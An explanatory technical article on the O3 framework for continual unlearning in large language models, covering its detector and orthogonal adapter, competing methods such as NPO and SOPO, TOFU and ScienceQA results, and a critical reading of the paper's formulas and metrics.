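# The O3 framework for continual unlearning in large language models

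## What is continual unlearning, and why is it hard?

O3 is a method for making a large language model stop giving out particular information when requests to delete data keep arriving. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token, or word fragment, at a time. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced O3 in *Practical Unlearning for Large Language Models* and published it in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. O3 is named after its two parts, an out-of-distribution detector and an orthogonal low-rank adapter, and is unrelated to OpenAI's o3 model.

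Machine unlearning is the wider problem of changing a trained model or system so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. One reason to do this is to protect privacy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that language models memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them, including social security numbers, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Another reason is copyright. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) cite The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Some developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, since a model that can troubleshoot a biology experiment might help someone build a biological weapon.

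The obvious remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. This gives the right result by definition, and Zhang and colleagues treat the retrained model as the ideal that other methods try to match with less computation. But the whole training run must be repeated for every request, which is slow even on a small scale. *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (Chen and Yang, 2023) reports that a three-billion-parameter model that classifies film reviews took about seven and a half hours to retrain without 0.5% of its 20,000 training examples. An older method divides the training data into slices and saves the model after training on each one, so that a deletion requires rerunning only part of the training. That still took more than four and a half hours, and it needs a great deal of storage. Large language models now train on trillions of tokens, so retraining one every time a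 user closes an account is impractical.

### What a method has to achieve

In continual unlearning, requests arrive one after another over the model's life. Each request is a batch of data to unlearn, called the forget set, which the method handles in one round. The retain set is data that a method uses during unlearning to keep the model's other knowledge intact. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget.

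Forgetting on its own is easy. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question gives nothing away and is useless, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Most methods therefore minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a measure of error that training pushes down. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, write the problem as

minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets, ℓ_f and ℓ_r for the losses on each, and λ for the weight that preservation gets. The methods against which Gao and colleagues measure O3 differ mainly in what they put into this formula.

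Gradient ascent leaves out the retain term and reverses ordinary training, so it makes the correct next tokens in the forget set less likely. It has no built-in stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that the parameter updates stay about the same size even for an example the model already gets wrong, so the model keeps drifting and ends up producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference (GradDif) adds the retain term to gradient ascent.

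Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to give a substitute answer to each forget-set question, which can be a refusal or, in a multiple-choice test, a randomly chosen option. This is ordinary training on new answers, so the loss is bounded below.

Zhang and colleagues' negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the original answer, but its push weakens as that probability falls. If r is the model's current probability for the answer divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss on one example is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

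Jia and colleagues kept the losses of GradDif and PO but changed the optimizer, the rule that turns a loss into parameter updates. Their second-order optimizer estimates how sharply the loss curves along each parameter and scales the update accordingly. Gao and colleagues call the resulting methods SOGD and SOPO.

EUL, Chen and Yang's method, is the most similar to O3 in this group. It freezes the original model and adds a small trainable layer for each unlearning request. Each layer is trained to reproduce the original model's outputs on retain data and to depart from them on forget data. A least-squares formula then merges the layers into one, using a stored matrix of statistics about earlier forget sets instead of the sets themselves. Training each layer still requires retain data.

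### The TOFU benchmark

Comparing such methods fairly requires knowing exactly what a model learned and from where, which is practically impossible with text scraped from the web. For *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. They chose details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance, because a generic prompt had first produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, whose books repeatedly featured echoes and whispers.

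A model first learns all 4,000 pairs through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The remaining invented authors serve as the retain set. Questions about real authors and world facts test whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge. Because the invented facts come only from these pairs, researchers can also train a comparison model without the forget set.

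*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and Gao and colleagues use its three forget sets as three successive requests of 40, 200 and 400 pairs. The set-up is artificial, and Ren and colleagues warn that further training of any kind tends to erase freshly fine-tuned knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much of the forgetting is due to the unlearning method. They also note that TOFU's retain set resembles its forget set far more closely than any data a real developer could count on having.

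### When there is no retain set

Gao and colleagues start from the difficulty of getting data to preserve a model's other abilities during unlearning. The original training data may be unavailable by the time a request arrives, for example because licences have expired or privacy rules restrict access. Choosing substitute data is also hard, because no one can predict which abilities a deletion will disturb. Some requests concern private or rare material, for which little comparable data exists.

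Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters on ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school curricula. They used four methods (EUL, PO, SOGD and SOPO) to make a model unlearn biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. The full retain set contained about 5,000 of the remaining ScienceQA questions. They repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller random subsets of it, down to a single question. After the last unlearning request, they tested the model on the kind of science questions it should still have been able to answer. Performance began to drop with EUL and SOGD when 20% of the retain set, or 1,000 questions, was left. At 5%, it had fallen markedly with all four methods.

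Five per cent is only 250 questions, but Gao and colleagues argue that the questions must be accurately labelled and come from the right subject area. For a planted backdoor or a private individual's records, they say, even 250 may be impossible to find.

Filling out the retain set with unrelated questions did little to protect the model's ability to answer science questions. In one experiment, growing shares of the set were replaced with questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Once these made up 90% of the set, the performance of all four methods dropped sharply, although about 500 science questions remained.

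Ren and colleagues describe a mechanism that may account for part of this. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on every word of a forget-set text, including harmless phrases such as "was born in". Only retain examples with similar wording repair that damage during training. The explanation fits EUL and SOGD, which both raise error on the forget set and were the first to weaken. It fits PO and SOPO less well, since neither uses a reversed loss. The test was also limited to accuracy on material closely related to what was forgotten, where having the right retain data would be expected to matter most.

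### Damage that accumulates

Even with a good retain set, an unlearning method must preserve the model's utility over repeated requests. Ren and colleagues point out that if each request reduces utility by 3%, 20 requests reduce it by about 45% (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). They add that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%.

Experiments support the general pattern. The benchmark *MUSE* (2024) split a 3.3-million-token forget set of news text into four parts and applied gradient ascent, NPO and variants of both to each part in turn. Utility fell significantly as the requests accumulated. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), a single round of gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on both forget and retain data dropped fast within 25 requests. Gao and colleagues saw similar cumulative losses on questions unrelated to the science being unlearned.

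The 45% figure assumes that every request does the same proportional damage. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect later requests to do more. It distinguishes accumulative decline, in which the harm from each round adds up, from cascading degradation, in which one round makes the next more harmful. Requests often resemble each other, as when several users of the same blogging site close their accounts. Unlearning one user's posts then also makes the model partly forget the next user's. When the next request arrives, the method still applies the same unlearning strength as before, which is now more than it needs.

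They tested this on TOFU with five requests, using NPO with a retain loss. Before each round, they measured the probability the model gave to the answers it was about to unlearn, and found it well below its original level. They then unlearned each of the five sets on its own, starting from the original model each time and aiming for a similar degree of forgetting. Sequential unlearning lost more utility per request, and the losses grew as the sequence went on. Matching the degree of forgetting makes the comparison convincing, because otherwise the sequential model might have lost more utility simply by forgetting more.

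Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for gradient ascent on a logistic model, a simple classifier with two possible answers. When two forget sets are correlated, unlearning the second after the first moves the parameters further than unlearning it alone, and the gap grows with the number of training steps. The proof is weaker evidence here than the experiment, because language models are much more complicated and parameter movement is only a proxy for lost utility.

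Besides accumulating damage, a long sequence of unlearning requests can cause interference, which the survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) describes as one removal weakening or reversing an earlier one. A continual method therefore has to preserve earlier removals as well as the model's utility.

A developer could avoid sequential unlearning by going back to the original model for each new request and unlearning everything requested so far at once. Ren and colleagues consider this a serious option. But it requires keeping every record that people have asked to have deleted, and Gao and colleagues assume that a forget set becomes unavailable once the developer has processed it, for the same privacy reasons that prompted the request. Unlearning in sequence also does not have to cause a steep decline. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) splits 400 TOFU pairs into five rounds,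 and its method, DareU, stays close to a retrained model on the forget set throughout while keeping what the paper calls a "decent" score on the retain set.

### Adapters and out-of-distribution detection

O3 builds on two existing techniques. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes what a large model does without altering the model's own parameters. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector h into an output Wh. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a trainable correction:

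h' = Wh + ABh

If W has U rows and V columns, then A is a U × K matrix and B is a K × V matrix, with K (the rank) far smaller than U or V. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the value Gao and colleagues use, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Their whole adapter takes up 39 megabytes, compared with 12,862 megabytes for the language model. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first, and training then adjusts only A and B. Because the correction ABh is a separate term, a system can scale it up or down for each input, and multiplying it by zero restores the original model.

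O3 must then determine how much of the correction to apply to each input. It does this with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which judges whether an input resembles a given body of data. A typical detector turns each known example into a list of numbers that reflects its content, measures how far a new input is from the known examples, and flags inputs that are too far away. In O3, the known examples are the forget sets. An ordinary classifier would also need examples of everything else, which a developer without a retain set lacks. Most earlier OOD detectors, however, relied on category labels for their known examples. Gao and colleagues assume that deletion requests come without labels, so they had to design a detector that learns from unlabelled text.

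## How does O3 work?

Each deletion request starts two training jobs. One updates the adapter attached to the language model, so that the model refuses or answers wrongly. The other trains a new detector to recognise text that resembles the request's forget set. When a user later asks a question, every detector scores it, and the highest resulting weight determines how strongly the adapter acts. For example, if a TOFU request covers the invented author Anara Yusifova, O3 has to stop the model from giving the answer it has learned, that a common theme in Yusifova's work is interpersonal relationships and growth, while leaving its answers about C.S. Lewis unchanged.

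### Training the adapter

O3 trains the adapter by preference optimization, with random labels for multiple-choice and classification tasks and refusals for TOFU. Gao and colleagues wrote a list of polite refusals, such as "That's a mystery to me as well", and assigned them at random to the forget-set questions. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the substitute answer y′ for each question x. Over N questions it is

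L_CE = −(1/N) · Σ log P(y′ | x)

There is no retain term, because O3 relies on the detector to keep the adapter away from other questions.

From the second request on, the loss has another term, the orthogonality penalty. The adapter's correction to a layer's output is ABh, which is a mixture of the columns of A, with B and the input h setting the amounts. The columns of A are therefore the directions in which the adapter can push the output. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. O3 takes the dot products between the columns of the previous request's matrix, A^(t−1), and those of the current one, A^t, then squares them and adds them up:

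L_orth = ‖(A^(t−1))ᵀ A^t‖²

The full loss is L_CE + 0.1 · L_orth. Gao and colleagues include L_orth to keep the unlearning of one request from interfering with the unlearning of another.

### One adapter or many?

O3's penalty closely resembles one that *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced for teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. That paper's method, O-LoRA, adds a new adapter for every task and freezes the earlier ones. The model applies the sum of all the adapters' corrections, and the penalty covers overlap between the new adapter and each earlier one. O3 has a single adapter. Training for each unlearning request starts from the version produced by the previous request, and the penalty covers overlap with that version only.

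Suppose, for example, that a layer's output has two numbers and A has one column. After the first request, A is (1, 0), so the adapter can change only the first number. On the second request, the penalty is zero when A's first component is zero, as in (0, 1). O-LoRA keeps both columns, so the model adds the new change to the old one. O3 replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), so fully enforcing the penalty would erase the change that suppressed the first request's answers, which the penalty is supposed to protect. Layers in the model Gao and colleagues used have thousands of dimensions, so later requests have more directions available, but O3 still stores only the latest A and B.

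Earlier forgetting could survive for two reasons. First, the orthogonality penalty is mild rather than a hard constraint, and training starts from the old adapter, so much of the old direction may remain. Second, the substitute answers are similar from one request to the next. An adapter that has just learned to refuse questions about ten invented authors may well refuse questions about two earlier ones, provided a detector still switches it on. The forgetting would then survive because refusal generalises, with little help from orthogonality. It would be less secure if one request called for refusals and the next for wrong multiple-choice answers.

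Wang and colleagues' results suggest that O-LoRA's accuracy depends more on keeping the old adapters, which O3 does not do, than on the penalty. They trained T5-large, a mid-sized language model, on a series of text-classification tasks and measured its average accuracy on all of them at the end. With one adapter trained throughout and no penalty, accuracy was 43.7%. Using a new adapter for each task raised it to 66.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 75.8%. On a sequence of 15 tasks, the three figures were 1.6%, 61.2% and 69.6%. These results may not carry over to O3, because none of the set-ups used a single adapter with a penalty, and learning tasks is different from unlearning facts.

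The usual reason for not keeping every old adapter is that memory use grows with the number of tasks. *Merge Before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2026) criticises methods that keep them all for this reason, and proposes merging them into one. Merging would save O3 only a modest amount of memory, since ten adapters at 39 megabytes each would take up about 3% as much space as the language model.

*Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also objects that B undermines the penalty and that the penalty weakens as requests accumulate. The first objection is partly right. If the old and new columns of A were exactly orthogonal, the two corrections would be orthogonal whatever B was. But training only reduces the overlap, and it can do so without changing the correction ABh. For example, dividing A by ten and multiplying B by ten leaves ABh the same but makes the penalty a hundred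 times smaller. B also determines which inputs trigger a correction, and the penalty doesn't limit that.

Their alternative penalises overlap between the old correction and the *change* the new request makes to it. In the two-dimensional example, training could then keep the push along the first axis and add one along the second, as a method with a single adapter needs to.

### Training a detector

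The detector is built on RoBERTa-large, a language model of about 355 million parameters that turns text into numerical features. O3 freezes RoBERTa and trains a small new adapter at each request. It keeps these adapters separate, unlike in the main language model, so a new detector cannot disturb an old one. O3 trains each adapter on a random 80% of the forget set and uses the other 20% to set the soft weight.

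The detector has to learn from unlabelled text, so each text serves as its own reference. O3 hides 15% of the tokens in a text and feeds the result to the detector, while a second copy of the detector, called the key encoder, reads the full text. After each batch, O3 moves the key encoder's parameters slightly towards the detector's instead of training them directly. This gives the detector a stable target to match.

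The contrastive entropy loss compares the two sets of features. The similarities between a masked text and the full texts in the batch act as probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy of such a set,

−Σ p_j · log p_j

measures how evenly it is spread. Entropy is zero when one text takes all the probability and highest when every text in the batch looks equally similar. Minimising it therefore favours features that pick out a clear match even when words are missing. O3 adds a masked-language loss, the ordinary exercise of guessing the hidden tokens, which adapts RoBERTa to the wording of the forget set.

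### Scoring a question

RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, and O3 computes a score at each one. At layer l, the detector averages the features of all the tokens in a text x into one list of 1,024 numbers, f_l(x). The score combines two distances.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the average of the forget set, taking account of how the forget set varies. A gap counts for little along a direction in which forget-set texts differ widely among themselves, and for a lot along one in which they hardly differ. With μ_l for the average and Σ_l for the covariance matrix, which records the variation, O3 uses

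d_Maha = (f_l(x) − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (f_l(x) − μ_l)

This treats the forget set as one roughly bell-shaped cloud, which Gao and colleagues admit may be inaccurate, particularly when examples are few or biased. The inverse Σ_l⁻¹ exists only if there are more examples than features, but the largest forget set in the main experiments, 1,192 biology questions, leaves about 954 for training, against 1,024 features. Any implementation therefore has to approximate the inverse.

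The second distance looks at individual examples. It finds the forget-set text whose features point in the most similar direction to those of x, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. O3 negates this value, so that a closer match gives a lower score, and multiplies it by 1,000 to bring it to the same scale as the first distance:

s_l(x) = d_Maha − 1,000 · (highest cosine similarity between x and any forget-set text)

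The 24 scores form a vector s(x). A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary from examples of a single kind, then draws a sphere around the score vectors of the training texts. If the sphere has centre c and radius R, the distance from a new text to its surface is

d(x) = |s(x) − c| − R

which is negative inside the sphere and positive outside.

### From distance to soft weight

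O3 then converts this distance into the soft weight, using the 20% of the forget set that it held back. The other 80%, which were used to fit the detector, look unrealistically close to the forget set because each text is its own nearest neighbour in the formula above, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The held-back texts show what distances to expect for unseen questions of the same kind. O3 fits one normal distribution to the distances of the 80% and another to those of the 20%, then mixes the two equally. P(d) is the share of the mixed distribution that lies below d, and d₀ is the distance at which P is one half.

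A question at d₀ is entirely typical of the forget set and should get the full weight. To measure how untypical another question is, O3 compares its distance d with the mirror-image point on the other side of the midpoint, 2d₀ − d. With p = P(d) and p′ = P(2d₀ − d), the weight from one detector is

w = σ(ζ · [1 − max(p, p′) + min(p, p′)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and ζ is 10. The expression in square brackets is 1 minus the gap between p and p′. If the mixed curve is a standard normal centred on d₀ = 0, the formula gives these weights:

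| Distance from d₀ | Value in brackets | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.317 | 0.96 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.046 | 0.61 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

As written, the formula never gives a weight below 0.5. The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bracket cannot be negative, and the sigmoid of a non-negative number is at least 0.5. The formula would therefore apply half of the adapter's correction to a question about the Statue of Liberty. Yet Gao and colleagues describe the weight as ranging from 0 to 1, and suggest detaching the adapter when the weight is low. A cut-off or a shifted sigmoid would make the formula match that description, and the code may contain one.

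Even at half weight, an adapter could have a large effect. Zhang, Wei and colleagues varied the weight of their own adapter on ScienceQA and found no forgetting below 0.3 and complete forgetting from 0.5 upwards. If O3's adapter responded in the same way, the detector would make almost no difference with a minimum weight of 0.5. But O3 scored 88.8% on TOFU's questions about real authors after three requests, against 89.0% for the original model. Its adapter may need a higher weight to take effect, or may have little effect on unrelated questions even without the detector. The weights in the experiments may also have fallen below 0.5.

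The formula is also symmetrical, so it lowers the weight of questions unusually deep inside the sphere as well as those far outside. A question two standard deviations nearer the centre than usual gets 0.61, although nothing suggests it is less related to the forget set. In the standard-normal example, about one forget-set question in twenty would get 0.61 or less, half of them on the inner side. Giving full weight to every question on the inner side of d₀ would avoid this.

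Zhang, Wei and colleagues rightly call O3's mapping from detector score to weight empirical, with no theory behind it. Their replacement is no less empirical, because it uses thresholds set separately for each dataset (10⁻⁸⁰ and 0.1 for ScienceQA, 0.2 and 1 for TOFU).

After computing a weight from every detector, O3 takes the largest, w(x), and applies it throughout the language model:

h′ = Wh + w(x) · ABh

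A question about Yusifova therefore switches on the adapter if it resembles any one forget set, because there is only one adapter. Each new request adds a detector, which can raise a question's weight but never lower it, so the chance of a false alarm can grow with each request.

### What O3 keeps and what it costs

O3 lets a developer delete the text of a forget set after processing it, but a good deal derived from that text has to stay:

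- the latest version of the language model's adapter, which replaces the previous one;
- one RoBERTa adapter for each request;
- the average and covariance matrix at each layer, for the Mahalanobis distance;
- the layer features of every text in the 80% portion, for the cosine similarity;
- the centre and radius of each sphere, and the mixed curve with its midpoint.

O3 needs the averages, covariance matrices and layer features to compute a score, but Gao and colleagues do not list them among the inputs for answering a question. At four bytes per number, the features take up about 98 kilobytes per text, or about 94 megabytes for the whole biology request. A full set of covariance matrices adds about 100 megabytes per request. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because a numerical trace of each deleted text remains for as long as its detector is in use. A developer acting on a legal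 request for erasure would have to determine whether that trace still counts as personal data.

O3 trains 20 million parameters, about 0.3% of the 6,758 million trained by the methods Gao and colleagues compare it with. It also uses half as much training data on TOFU, 640 examples instead of 1,280, because it has no retain set. The parameter count seems to omit the detectors. Zhang, Wei and colleagues give it more precisely as 19.99 million, which is exactly the number of parameters in rank-8 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of the language model's 32 layers, without the detectors' RoBERTa model.

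O3 needs 11.6% more storage than the language model alone. Nearly all of the extra space is for the detector, which takes up 1,450 megabytes. If each of RoBERTa's parameters takes four bytes, less than 100 megabytes of that is left for the rest of the detector, which is too little for the covariance matrices of several requests.

O3 reportedly uses 5.6% more computation to answer questions than the language model alone. The language model takes 13,215 million arithmetic operations by itself and 13,255 million with its adapter, and detection adds 709 million. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the detection figure covers one detector or all of them. It probably covers one, because a model of this type needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and twice RoBERTa's 355 million parameters is 710 million. The detectors share the frozen RoBERTa but have different adapters,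 so each needs its own pass over the question. If the figure does cover only one detector, the extra computation would be about 22% after the four ScienceQA requests and 54% after ten requests. The percentage would be lower for long answers, because the detectors read the question once while the language model needs more computation for every token it writes.

Gao and colleagues suggest running the detectors in parallel, which would shorten the wait without reducing the computation. They also propose replacing RoBERTa with features from the language model itself, which they estimate would cut the extra computation by 95% and the extra storage by nearly 90%. They note that the scoring method might need redesigning first, because models that generate text one token at a time may produce less consistent features from layer to layer.

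## What did the authors' experiments show?

Gao and colleagues tested O3 mainly on ScienceQA, TOFU's invented authors, and CLINC150, in which a model reads a customer's message and names the intent behind it, such as a bank transfer. The four deletion requests for ScienceQA covered 1,192 questions in biology, 595 in physics, 403 in chemistry and 237 in economics. The requests for TOFU were its three forget sets, and CLINC150 had three requests of 400 messages each, about work, travel and home.

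Gao and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. They first fine-tuned it on the material they would later make it unlearn. They averaged the main results over three random seeds. The comparison methods had a full retain set, while O3 had none.

All the main scores are accuracies. Sample-level unlearning (S.U.) is accuracy on the forget-set questions used in unlearning, and distribution-level unlearning (D.U.) is accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind, so lower is better for both. Retained distribution (R.D.) is accuracy on closely related material that the model should still handle well, so higher is better. Each task also includes two datasets for testing less closely related abilities.

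### TOFU

TOFU answers are free text. To score one, Gao and colleagues compared its meaning with that of the true answer and several false ones, using a model that turns sentences into numbers. They counted the answer as correct if the true one was closest. After the third request, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Method | S.U. | D.U. | R.D. | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
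| O3 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| SOPO | 34.5 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| PO | 38.2 | 47.1 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| EUL | 80.1 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |

O3 forgot far more than any other method that left the model usable, and lost less than one point on each measure of utility. Gradient ascent forgot about as much but made the model unusable. Its S.U. of 17.1% is roughly what meaningless answers would score on this test, since some will happen to be closest to the true answer. O3's 15.5% is therefore probably about as low as the score can usefully go.

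PO matched O3's S.U. of 12.5% after the first request, but a gap opened as later requests raised PO's score to 30.5% and then 38.2%. A longer test with five smaller requests showed a similar pattern for SOPO, whose S.U. rose from 24.4% to 54.2% while its R.D. fell from 84.2% to 75.2%. O3 changed less, with its S.U. rising from 13.0% to 17.0% and its R.D. falling from 85.7% to 85.2%.

O3 also worked with very small forget sets. With ten questions per request, its S.U. after the third request was 23.7%, compared with 47.7% for SOPO. This is surprisingly good, because an 80/20 split leaves only eight questions to train the detector and two to calibrate the soft weight.

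Some of the methods compared with O3 may have performed worse than they could have. Zhang and colleagues, who devised NPO, combined it with a retain loss to make a model forget 20% and 30% of TOFU, and a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model trained without that data. After they tuned the weights of the two losses, the method passed the same test at 50% and 90%. In the O3 experiments, a model treated with NPO still answered 77.6% of a 10% forget set correctly. The two measures differ, but a model that still answers three-quarters of the questions correctly can hardly resemble one that was never trained on them. Gao and colleagues used each method's default settings with some modifications, and better tuning might have narrowed O3's lead.

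They also compared O3, SOPO and PO with a reference model trained only on the retain set. After the third request, the similarity scores were 0.865 for O3, 0.768 for SOPO and 0.623 for PO. If these are p-values, as in the usual TOFU test, all three are well above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the differences between them mean little.

### ScienceQA, CLINC150 and hazardous knowledge

On ScienceQA, O3's S.U. after four requests was 9.3%, compared with 29.6% for SOPO and 59.9% for PO. All three kept R.D. at about 90%. GradDif and SOGD scored lower than O3 on the forget questions, but their answers were often empty or full of repeated tokens. Gao and colleagues count that as failed unlearning, because the model can no longer give a meaningful reply.

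O3 was less effective at forgetting on CLINC150. Its S.U. was 10.3% after the first request, 50.5% after the second and 40.6% after the third, so the model still correctly classified two in five of the messages it was meant to forget. PO did worse, at 56.2%. Gao and colleagues discount EUL's score of 0, which looks like perfect forgetting, for the same reason they discount GradDif and SOGD. That is reasonable if the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, since such a model would sometimes guess right. A developer who only wanted to stop the answers might judge EUL less harshly. EUL kept 81.3% accuracy on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, and 76.3% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 86.6% and 89.0% for O3.

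The CLINC150 results also weaken the case that other methods need plenty of retain data. With 1% of the retain set, PO still had an R.D. of 99.3%, higher than O3's 97.8%, and SOPO had 97.3%. On TOFU, the same cut reduced SOPO's R.D. from 80.2% to 67.5%. The amount of retain data a method needs evidently depends on the task. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* claims in its abstract that O3 consistently achieves the best unlearning and the best utility, which is too strong for the CLINC150 results. The 2024 version claimed only the best trade-off between the two.

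On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, O3 reduced S.U. to 11.5% after requests covering biology and chemistry, compared with 24.8% for SOPO and 20.4% for PO. But WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. SOPO scored close to that level, while O3 scored well below it, and O3 also scored only 12.8% on unseen questions. Unless many of O3's replies were not valid options, it could avoid the right answers that often only by using some knowledge of them. A lower score is therefore better only down to the level of guessing.

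Gao and colleagues also used O3 to reduce toxic output, splitting 200 harmful examples into three requests. After the last request, O3's toxicity score on prompts from the same source was 0.046, compared with about 0.071 for both PO and SOPO. O3 scored about the same as SOPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

### Which parts of O3 matter?

Gao and colleagues removed or changed parts of O3 to see what each contributed. Small differences in these tests mean little, because the same settings gave noticeably different results across experiments. O3's final S.U. on CLINC150 was 40.6% in the main test and 35.0% in these tests. On ScienceQA it was 9.3% in one experiment and 16.3% in another.

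Without the orthogonality penalty, R.D. on CLINC150 fell from 97.0% at the normal setting to 21.8%. The penalty did not improve forgetting on that dataset, where S.U. was 33.3% without it and 35.0% with it. On ScienceQA, the penalty improved forgetting, reducing S.U. from 15.3% to 9.3%, and R.D. hardly changed.

The CLINC150 result is odd because the detector is supposed to keep the adapter away from retained material. If it had worked, R.D. would have stayed near the original 99.8% however bad the adapter was. Instead, R.D. was 21.8%, so the adapter spoiled the answers to more than three-quarters of the retained messages. The penalty, rather than the detector, seems to have protected utility on this task.

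The penalty may do this by limiting how much the adapter learns. Doubling its weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raised R.D. on CLINC150 slightly, to 98.5%, but S.U. also rose, to 51.2%. A test of adapter size on ScienceQA fits this explanation. The penalty sums one squared dot product for each pair of old and new columns, or 64 terms at rank 8 and 16,384 at rank 128. On the first request, where there is no penalty, the rank-128 adapter had an S.U. of 13.2%, close to that of most smaller adapters. On the next three requests, its S.U. rose to 30.7%, 42.1% and 46.7%. At rank 32, S.U. was only 5.8% after the last request. A large adapter has more capacity to learn refusals or wrong answers, so the rank-128 adapter probably failed because the penalty had become too strong.

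O3's detector did well where Gao and colleagues tested it directly. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random forget-set question as more typical of the forget set than a random question from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored between 92.5% and 97.8% against TOFU's retained authors, whose biographies GPT-4 wrote in the same style, and above 99% on ScienceQA. It also beat versions that used only one of its two distances, only the last layer of RoBERTa, or an older training loss. The comparison did not include CLINC150, where the R.D. of 21.8% suggests the detector performed much worse.

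Gao and colleagues also replaced the soft weight with an all-or-nothing rule, and S.U. on ScienceQA rose from 9.3% to 38.0%. They present this as evidence for soft weighting, but the result doesn't fit the rule they describe. The rule switches the adapter fully on when a question's distance from the detector's sphere lies between the smallest and largest distances in the forget set. Every forget-set question meets that condition by definition, so all of them should get the full adapter, and S.U. should be about as low as with soft weights, or lower. Either the code used a different rule or something else went wrong.

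Another test varied ζ, the scaling constant in the soft weight's formula. At ζ = 1, the published formula can produce only weights between 0.50 and 0.73, yet S.U. on ScienceQA was 10.0% and R.D. was 91.1%, almost the same as at the usual setting of 10. Weights in such a narrow range could separate forget questions from retained ones only if the adapter's effect changed sharply somewhere within that range. Otherwise, either the adapter must have learned to leave the answers to most other science questions unchanged without much help from the detector, or the code must calculate the weight differently.

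### The Unlearning-Utility Ratio

To combine forgetting and utility in one number, Gao and colleagues divide the total fall in S.U. and D.U. by the total loss on the three utility measures. The ICLR version misprints the denominator, but the 2024 version gives it as the sum of those losses. For TOFU after the third request, the ratios are:

O3: (69.8 + 70.3) / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 140.1 / 1.3 ≈ 108

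SOPO: (50.8 + 50.0) / (5.6 + 2.3 + 2.1) = 100.8 / 10.0 ≈ 10

O3 appears to be more than ten times as good, although it forgot only 1.4 times as much. The rest of the difference comes from dividing by a utility loss close to zero. Each of O3's three utility scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across the seeds. The ratio would have been 74 if all three had been 0.2 points lower, and 200 if all three had been 0.2 points higher. It is undefined for a method with no utility loss and negative for one that slightly improves utility.

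The ratio can also be higher when unlearning is worse. When O3 had only ten TOFU questions per request, it forgot less than with the full sets, but its utility loss happened to be 0.9 points instead of 1.3. Assuming the same starting accuracies, its ratio rises to about 139. The individual scores are a better guide, and on TOFU O3 beats SOPO on every measure.

### Do the scores cover earlier requests?

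In the public release, TOFU's three forget sets appear to be nested, with the first set's two authors included in the second set's ten, and those ten in the third set's twenty. If so, the second request repeats all 40 questions from the first, and half of the third request's 400 questions are repeats. Each later round would then train the adapter on the earlier questions again, so a method could still score well even if its earlier forgetting had worn off.

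Researchers have also tested other methods in this way. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) uses the same sequence. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) instead divides the 200-question set into five requests of two authors each, which is a better test because no author appears twice.

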